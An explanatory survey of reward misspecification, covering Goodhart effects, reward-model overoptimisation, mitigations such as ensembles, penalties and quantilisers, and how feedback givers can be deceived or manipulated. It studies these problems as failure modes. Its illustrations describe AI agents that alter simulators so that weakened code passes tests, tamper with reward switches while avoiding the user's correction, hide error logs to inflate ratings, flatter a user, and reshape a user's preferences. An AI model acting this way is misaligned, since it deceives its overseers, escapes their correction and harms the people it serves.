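Including everything people care about doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2009 Yudkowsky described human value as fragile, meaning that a world optimised for a slightly wrong description of it could be worth almost nothing. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, turn this into several theorems. One of their examples is a system that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction:

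| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people about three of the four states and still chooses the crash. With 20 switches there would be about a million states, and a single mistake could be enough to make the system choose the worst one. If people regard no state as perfect, a system that prefers the worst state can always pass a test that allows even one disagreement. For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that such a system exists however strict the test is, as long as it allows some disagreement. They construct the system by taking the correct values and adding an extremely thin spike at the worst state.

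They also consider systems that optimise for all the right things but give them the wrong relative weights. A restaurant system might count both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice all satisfaction to serve more meals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related mistake, in which the score slightly rewards a step on the way to the goal. In its example, reaching the goal gives a large reward but commits the system to a long period of low reward afterwards. Staying at the intermediate step earns only a twentieth as much each time, but the system can earn it repeatedly, so it never goes on to the goal. A health assistant that earned points for booked appointments as well as for recovery could have a similar incentive to keep patients coming back.

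Cross and colleagues say that these theorems establish what is possible but don't show how likely it is. They describe their spike as unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The likelihood depends on the kinds of mistake training tends to produce, which their model leaves out. A strong optimiser would find a spike if there was one, but a typical reward model might not have one at the worst possible state.

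### Objectives that reward only outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that disaster is the normal result for a broad class of objectives, those based on the outcomes a system brings about, whatever actions it takes to get there. With such an objective, a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the system may find a route, and an outcome, that the designer never considered.

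In the paper's model, the designer specifies a proxy once, before the system learns how the world works. The system then learns this perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper defines catastrophe using two reference values. The first is the value of behaviour unconnected to either the world or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot falling over and lying there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second is the value that results when a perfectly capable system pursues an arbitrary objective, perhaps by rearranging the world into something unrecognisable. The paper predicts that the second value will be far lower, and it counts performance below a chosen threshold between the two as catastrophic.

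Their theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences if the system is to stay above the threshold. In simplified form,

information needed ≥ D / p

The number p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the outcome most likely to be attainable. D measures how much better the threshold is than the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and it grows when good outcomes are rare. Dividing by p accounts for the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs to list roughly a million good ones to have a reasonable chance that the system can reach one.

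Suppose values run from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, and if p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which would be expensive but not impossible. The authors have much larger numbers in mind for a coding agent that runs a company's software for years. They suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

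In one illustration, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The score improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there would be too many others to list in advance.

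A clumsy agent could hardly cause this blackout, because it would struggle to get any change accepted. The paper's more encouraging theorem, Goldilocks' Law, shows that limited optimisation can help. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation together do better than uninformed behaviour, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. A crude score can help a system choose between ordinary options, even if it would be a disastrous guide to unusual ones. The theorem doesn't establish how large the benefit is or how a developer could find the right strength.

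### How much depends on the assumptions?

The information theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People generalise much better than this, and somebody who knows that one blackout is bad doesn't need to be told separately about a blackout the next day. Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value and p is the chance of reaching the most attainable group. They argue that p could still be tiny, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems doubtful, since a broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely" should be much easier to reach than any exact sequence of events within it. If the system could nearly always reach that group, the requirement in the numerical example would fall from 4 million bits to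 about 4.

This is probably the strongest objection to the theorem, but in practice someone still has to specify "safely" well enough that an extremely capable system can't satisfy the description in a dangerous way. Human writing might supply much of the necessary information, and language models learn from a great deal of it. But that writing also contains information about how the world works, while the theorem assumes that the proxy depends on the world only through the designer's preferences. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to models trained on human text.

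The theorem also needs most outcomes to be nearly worthless. If an arbitrary objective yielded 0.4 instead of 0.001, D would fall from about 4 bits to about 0.03. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same authors (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) revisit this part of the argument and call their earlier kind of definition problematic because it relies on a guess about what a very capable system with an arbitrary objective would do.

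The new definition starts from the baseline value, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. It compares this with the orthogonal value, which is the value of a simple course of events that has no connection to what people want. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In a toy grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the good state people have already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is zero, so a system that achieved 3.9 would have destroyed half of the benefit, and its performance would be catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase also does worse than the baseline, but only slightly.

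One argument that a fall to the orthogonal value would be a disaster uses the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. A program that filled a billion cells with random blocks would almost certainly produce no city, so the players would lose everything they had built. It would also almost certainly produce nothing they hated, such as a city of giant spiders. The orthogonal value therefore models indifference better than the worst possible outcome does, because the worst outcome would require malice. The definition depends somewhat on the programming language used to judge what is simple, and it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The Minecraft argument also seems more convincing for a system that can rearrange the physical world than for a chatbot choosing between fluent answers, many of which are harmless.

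Developers can also avoid relying on a fixed objective. They can watch what a system does, correct the score and let the system ask about doubtful cases, as Marklund and colleagues recommend. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a changing proxy can lead to the best possible state if it always includes the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the machine leaves the others unchanged. Neth points out that developers would then have to be able to measure every attribute, which would leave little reason to use a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping optimisation whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This works only if people notice the problem in time and the system lets them intervene.

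*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) stresses that no real system optimises perfectly, because models have limited capacity, learn from finite data and stop training before they reach the best solution. The paper argues that these imperfections make models less safe by adding another gap between what developers want and what the model does, although Goldilocks' Law gives some support to the opposite view. It describes strong Goodhart effects as the plausible default under heavy optimisation. Since nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, it calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

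The theorems support caution more strongly than they support assuming harm by default. They give harmful results under some combinations of tails and dependence and good results under others, and nobody has measured how common each combination is in current systems. A developer who can't predict when further optimisation will start to do harm may still be able to detect it, given some measure of quality other than the score.

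## How far can a reward model be optimised before results get worse?

Finding out when further optimisation starts to do harm requires measuring true quality as the reward model's score rises. Paying people to do this would be expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true objective. They used its preferences in 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Several later studies use the same design.

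### Two curves that rise and fall

The gold score rose and then fell with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each curve. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score is scaled so that the starting policy scores zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

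reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets how quickly the score rises early on, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. Both numbers depend on the method and the proxy.

The gold score peaks where its slope reaches zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β times that distance.

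The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling depends only on n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an invented example gives these results:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Drawing sixteen answers gives about four-fifths of the largest possible gain, and drawing forty times the optimal number loses only 7 per cent of that gain. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20 and falls back to zero when it reaches about 148.

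Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000. The formula then predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gains and the same losses, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

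### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimised further before results got worse. As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that larger proxies score unfamiliar answers more reliably.

More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a substantial difference, while training on the same ones four times made none.

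The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started with better answers. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covered only two model sizes.

Developers can also pause to collect fresh feedback on the model's current answers and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, using k rounds instead of one to cover the same total distance d raises the gold score by βd log k. In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise it from 1.79 to 4.28. The real benefit could be much smaller, because Gao and colleagues didn't test repeated rounds and expected the formula to fail over short distances.

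### The KL penalty in practice

A larger KL penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so developers could have reached the same gold score by stopping training earlier. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

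A divergence that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), one set of experiments replaced the KL penalty with a reward for varied outputs. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediately collapsing, but a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely at similar divergences. Well-tuned training with the usual KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

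*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the proxy's error has a known ceiling at each distance, limiting the distance guarantees a limit on how far the score can overstate quality. For a real reward model, that ceiling has to be found empirically, and there may be no useful ceiling if the errors are heavy-tailed.

### The same pattern without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is probably the best-known way to skip the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty to solve for the reward. Apart from a constant, an answer's reward equals the penalty weight β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Training can therefore use the policy's own probabilities to score answers.

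In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting points, their summaries won more of these comparisons at first and then fewer. With a loose KL limit, most models did best within the first quarter of the training data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation when trained with IPO.

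The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show which shape is right. Adding a correction for length didn't prevent the decline. How accurately a DPO or SLiC model's implied scores predicted preferences had almost no relationship to the quality of its summaries, so a developer watching only that accuracy would probably miss the point where quality peaked.

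Wang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation is intrinsic to training on preferences and isn't specific to the usual RLHF procedure.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the largest achievable gain grows like the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.

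Their model has a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of them is relevant to any one question. The starting policy chooses among the relevant answers regardless of their true rewards, so its average gain is zero.

Two separate limits apply to any better policy, and the first comes from the KL divergence. A standard inequality shows that a policy within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). Since d = √K, the limit is a straight line in d, like the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve.

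The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new question. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best of N normally distributed rewards is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Putting the two limits together, and adding 1 to cover the case where no compared answer is relevant, gives

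gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and p is 1 per cent. The data limit is then about 4.17 standard deviations, and allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 can't raise it. Doubling the comparisons would raise it only to 4.33. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons and a suitable proxy can come within a constant factor of the bound, even when the preferences are noisy.

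The bound suggests increasing K in line with log(pM). Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, so the rule is more useful for adjusting an existing limit than for setting one from scratch. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which in best-of-n sampling means drawing about ten times as many answers.

This theory explains why the gains run out, but not why the results get worse. The proxy in the proof makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real proxies also make avoidable mistakes. Optimising one beyond the data limit brings no further gain and may make the results worse.

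Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. With the smallest proxy and noiseless preferences, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 per cent for M itself.

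Plain log M accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the two fit this proxy about equally well. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences, log M did slightly better. The square root had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. The fits also test how the peak grows with data, and don't directly test the rule for choosing K. The study didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning, but approximated the result by reweighting answers from the starting model.

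### Stopping early with a guarantee

A developer who can't measure the gold score needs another way to decide when to stop optimising. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for decision problems in which a system moves between a finite number of states. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward rises fastest.

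The policy starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. True reward rises too if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the policy reaches a face of the shape, it has to slide along that face, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. If the proxy's direction is at most θ from the true reward's, the policy's new path could be as much as φ + θ from the true reward's direction. True reward might start to fall once that sum passes 90 degrees.

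The developer should therefore stop when φ exceeds 90 degrees minus θ. The developer can detect this from how fast the proxy is rising, because that rate is proportional to the cosine of φ. If θ is 30 degrees, the developer should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its unobstructed rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many combinations of small artificial environments and reward functions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases, and their stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But using the rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward consistent with θ could begin to fall. The rule also fails if the developer's estimate of θ is too low. In a large system, estimating θ would require some way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement.

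### Several reward models, and pessimism about their scores

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can show that a high score is unreliable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They then combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

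Suppose the five models score a false reassurance at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 6.0, and all score sound advice at 2.2. The false reassurance ranks higher on average score, by 2.8 to 2.2, but the sound advice ranks higher on lowest score, by 2.2 to 1.9. Subtracting half the variance from the average also ranks the sound advice higher, since it reduces the false reassurance's score to about 1.5 and leaves the sound advice at 2.2.

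The experiments gave similar results. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, while averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation when the preferences were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent without noise and 75 per cent with it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

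Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the bad answer. That becomes less likely when the models share their training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles work better when each member is pretrained separately. Separate pretraining takes a lot of computing, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even ordinary ensembles need extra memory and computing. The design in *Scalable Ensembling* needs less because it gives one shared language model several small scoring layers, but the members presumably share more errors as a result. No ensemble would help if the raters had preferred the false reassurance, because every member would learn the same preference.

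Developers can also be cautious with a single reward model by changing the penalty. Chi-squared (χ²) divergence averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, minus one, instead of its logarithm, so it grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common. Here are the shares that result from a KL penalty with a weight of 1 and a χ² penalty with a weight of 0.5:

| Answer | Starting share | With KL penalty | With χ² penalty |
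|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 point above an equally common answer | 50% | 73% | 75% |
| Scores 20 points above all the others | 0.0001% | 99.8% | 0.002% |

The two penalties have almost the same effect on the ordinary choice, but only the χ² penalty keeps the extreme answer rare. Like the KL penalty, it suppresses an excellent answer as much as one that exploits the reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes this way of reweighting answers as the more pessimistic strategy.

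Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the χ² penalty when the model answers, without retraining it. Their algorithm draws many answers and accepts or rejects them so that high-scoring answers get only limited extra weight. They prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold, whereas their method doesn't get worse as n grows. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-n but levelled off with their method.

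They also prove that no method can fully make up for a poor reward model. If good answers are rare under the starting policy, a reward model can fail to identify them even when its average error is small. Suppose the ideal policy gives only answers that the starting policy gives 1 per cent of the time, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers is 0.1. Every method then falls at least 0.25 short of the ideal policy in at least one case.

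### Penalising where the actions lead

A penalty on individual actions can miss harm that builds up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a system that controls insulin for people with diabetes, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each step the system gives slightly less insulin than the starting policy would. Each change looks small, but over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

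Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the system reaches each state and takes each action there. Their theorem uses r, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² is the divergence between the new and old frequencies. If r is 0.9, χ² is 4 and the proxy has risen by 1.8, true reward must have risen by at least 1.0. If χ² is 25, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing.

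They tested the idea in simulators. All the true rewards below are negative, so closer to zero is better. The traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
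| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, penalising actions prevented the disaster but left patients no better off than the starting policy did. Using χ² divergence on the actions didn't help either, so the improvement came from penalising states. The table shows the best penalty weight for each method as judged by true reward, which a developer normally couldn't see. However, the state-based penalties also performed well over a wider range of weights.

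For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because no later state depends on the answer. They differ in long conversations and in tasks where an AI agent uses tools. If the health assistant nudged Anna slightly in every reply, a penalty on each reply might stay small even as she reached a state that few users of the original model would reach. A state-based penalty could reflect this, but only if the developer could measure the relevant changes in Anna.

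### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative to maximising the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her quantiliser, which starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top 10 per cent, or some other fraction q.

A quantiliser that chooses from the top fraction q of actions makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If no action has a negative cost, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the original distribution, even if the score doesn't reflect the cost at all. For example, if ordinary behaviour causes an accident once in 10,000 decisions, a top-10-per-cent quantiliser causes one at most once in 1,000. Choosing from the top 1 per cent raises that limit to one in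 100. Taylor also proves that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

The limit depends on how rare the bad actions were initially. In Gans's health assistant example, false reassurance has the highest score and a starting probability of 2 per cent. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top-scoring half of the answers gives false reassurance 4 per cent of the time and achieves an average quality of 0.88, which is better than best-of-n achieves with any n. If it uses the top 10 per cent, false reassurance appears 20 per cent of the time and average quality falls to 0.80. If it uses the top 1 per cent, false reassurance appears every time. The developer still has to choose the fraction q without knowing where the bad answers are.

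*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilisation, which here means choosing at random among states with high observed reward, to systems whose observed reward is wrong in some states. This gives up some observed reward but often earns more true reward than maximising does, because a maximiser may stay in the one state where the error is largest. The paper's performance guarantee can become much weaker if the system has to spend most of its time travelling between high-reward states.

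According to MIRI, ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the risks multiply. A choice from the top 10 per cent can make a harmful action up to ten times as likely, so ten such choices in a row could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely. The developer could apply the method once to whole plans, but would then need a trustworthy distribution of plans. Harmful habits that are common in ordinary behaviour also remain common, whatever q the developer chooses.

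### Deciding which answers to check

Nearly all these remedies depend on knowing something about the proxy's errors, and experts who check only typical answers can miss the rare answers that matter most.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose checking a different sample, a method they call envelope sampling. They first find out what the model would produce if it were optimised against the uncorrected score. They then sample from those answers, giving extra weight to the less common ones, and use experts' labels for this sample to correct the score before the final training.

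In the simplest model, there is one good answer and many kinds of bad answer that the score overrates. Each expert label corrects the score of only one kind. If 100 bad kinds together make up one in 1,000 of the AI's ordinary answers, about 1,500 labels have a 95 per cent chance of correcting them all with envelope sampling. With ordinary sampling, even 71,000 labels would very probably leave enough uncorrected for strong optimisation to exploit.

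Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried the method on clinical notes and on a task designed to produce sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Reward hacking fell when they corrected the score with labels from envelope samples, but not when they used labels from ordinary samples. The theory assumes that the uncorrected score is already fairly close to the true objective, which developers usually can't verify. The method also relies on experts being able to recognise bad answers.

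### What a gold model can't show

Most of the language-model results above treat the score from a "gold" reward model as the truth. This makes the experiments affordable, but it also means that an answer citing an invented study counts as an improvement if the gold model scores it highly. The scores therefore can't show when an assistant is exploiting the gold model's own weaknesses. Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train a chatbot directly on their gold model for comparison, because they had found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

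Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that human labels can differ from what the labellers want, while their experiments measure only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learnt to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also mention that reward models may be very similar to one another. If the proxy and the gold model share mistakes, the measured gap between them will be too small.

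A gold model's standards are also fixed, whereas months of flattery could make Anna's ratings more generous, and she could come to care less about her health at eighty. These experiments mainly test the last of the four links between Anna's values and the score, the reward model's prediction of her feedback. A developer who stopped training at the peak of the gold score could still have produced an assistant that misleads Anna or changes what she wants.

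## How can the person who gives the feedback become a target?

Anna's ratings depend on what she has seen, what she believes and what she cares about, and the health assistant's answers can affect all three. Her ratings set the reward, so one way to raise it is to change her.

### The path through the person

The health assistant's answer can earn a thumbs-up by improving Anna's health or by changing how she judges the answer. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) draw such routes as diagrams, with arrows from a system's actions to the things they affect and on to the reward. They say that a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward.

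Changing Anna's judgement can be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows in the diagram runs from the assistant's answers through her judgement to the reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that it is one, because an arrow means only that one thing could affect another, and Anna might be very hard to sway.

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between plus one and minus one. To earn the most observed reward, it should set both rewards to plus one, collect everything and avoid the user, because the correction would help the user but reduce the agent's reward.

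The easiest way for an AI to influence a human rater may be to change what she sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while its user reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages, so when the log shows no errors, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or tried to install the software, failed and hid the errors.

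Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to her, an untouched computer 0, and a hidden failure −6 because it will take longer to find. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a clean log hides a failure, she values the clean log at −1.2. She therefore rates the hidden failure 3.8 points above the visible one, although it is 1 point worse. The hidden failure looks 4.8 points better than it is, a difference that Lang and colleagues call the overestimation error.

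They prove that if RLHF produces a policy that looks best to the user but isn't, the policy must have at least one of two faults. It may make its results look better than they are, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may give up something of real value to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The problem would disappear if the user knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider that unrealistic.

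A system can also change people's beliefs by telling them things. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's savings and reports false gains, though their model leaves out such reports. They also assume that the user's values never change. The software user would correct their rating after seeing the full log, and the saver would do the same after seeing a bank statement, but no document would make Anna care about her later years again.

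### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Developers usually train a reward model and then optimise against it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that do both at once, so that their actions can affect which reward function they end up with.

In the main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Pursuing the banker goal will earn 10 points and the doctor goal 1, so the child would score more with the banker goal.

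Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts that the learner's actions can't alter. They call it unriggable if the learner's choices can't change the average goal it expects to end up with, and riggable if they can. The child's rule is always to adopt the answer, but its classification depends on what the child knows about the parents:

| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
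|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents agree, the right career is settled before the child asks, and either parent can reveal it. The child's expected score is 5.5 points, and choosing which parent to ask can't raise it.

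Independent answers give the same average, so the child still can't favour one career. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on which parent it asks. No fact about the family determines the right career before the child asks, so the child isn't simply discovering it.

When the child knows how its parents disagree, asking the mother earns 10 points and asking the father earns 1, so the child chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

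Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse for every possible goal. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career follows. By asking the father instead, a future banker would score 10 rather than 9, and a future doctor would score 1 rather than 0. The child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to banking and 9 points, while the father's leads to medicine and 1 point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a result certain to be worse for every possible goal.

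They also trained agents in a small simulated world with money, a stethoscope and two parents. Each step lost the agent 0.1 points, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learnt not to ask. Until it asked, its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so taking the money scored 4.9 points by its own count. By the mother's standard, taking the money scored −0.1, and going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. A health assistant could similarly score better by never asking Anna a question whose answer would oblige it to give unwelcome advice.

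An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black. Normally it earns a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the goals so that it earns a point if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50 per cent chance that its goal is for white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains by swapping, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. The definition covers only how likely each goal is, so the agent can exploit the match between its goal and the side it plays.

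Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the equivalent process may need peculiar goals, which makes the result less reassuring. In the example where the parents answer independently, if both would say "banker", the child's true goal in the equivalent process is one and a half times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal. This gives the right averages, but it hardly seems to describe what anyone in the family wants.

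### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The parents in these examples never change their minds, but a system that talks to the same person repeatedly may be able to change that person's mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP).

An ordinary Markov decision process has the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and each action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world.

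In their example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates the idea and values the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his original state. Suppose leaving him alone earns nothing, and the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them. Showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps earns

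−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

That is −100 over one step, zero over two and 100 over three. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

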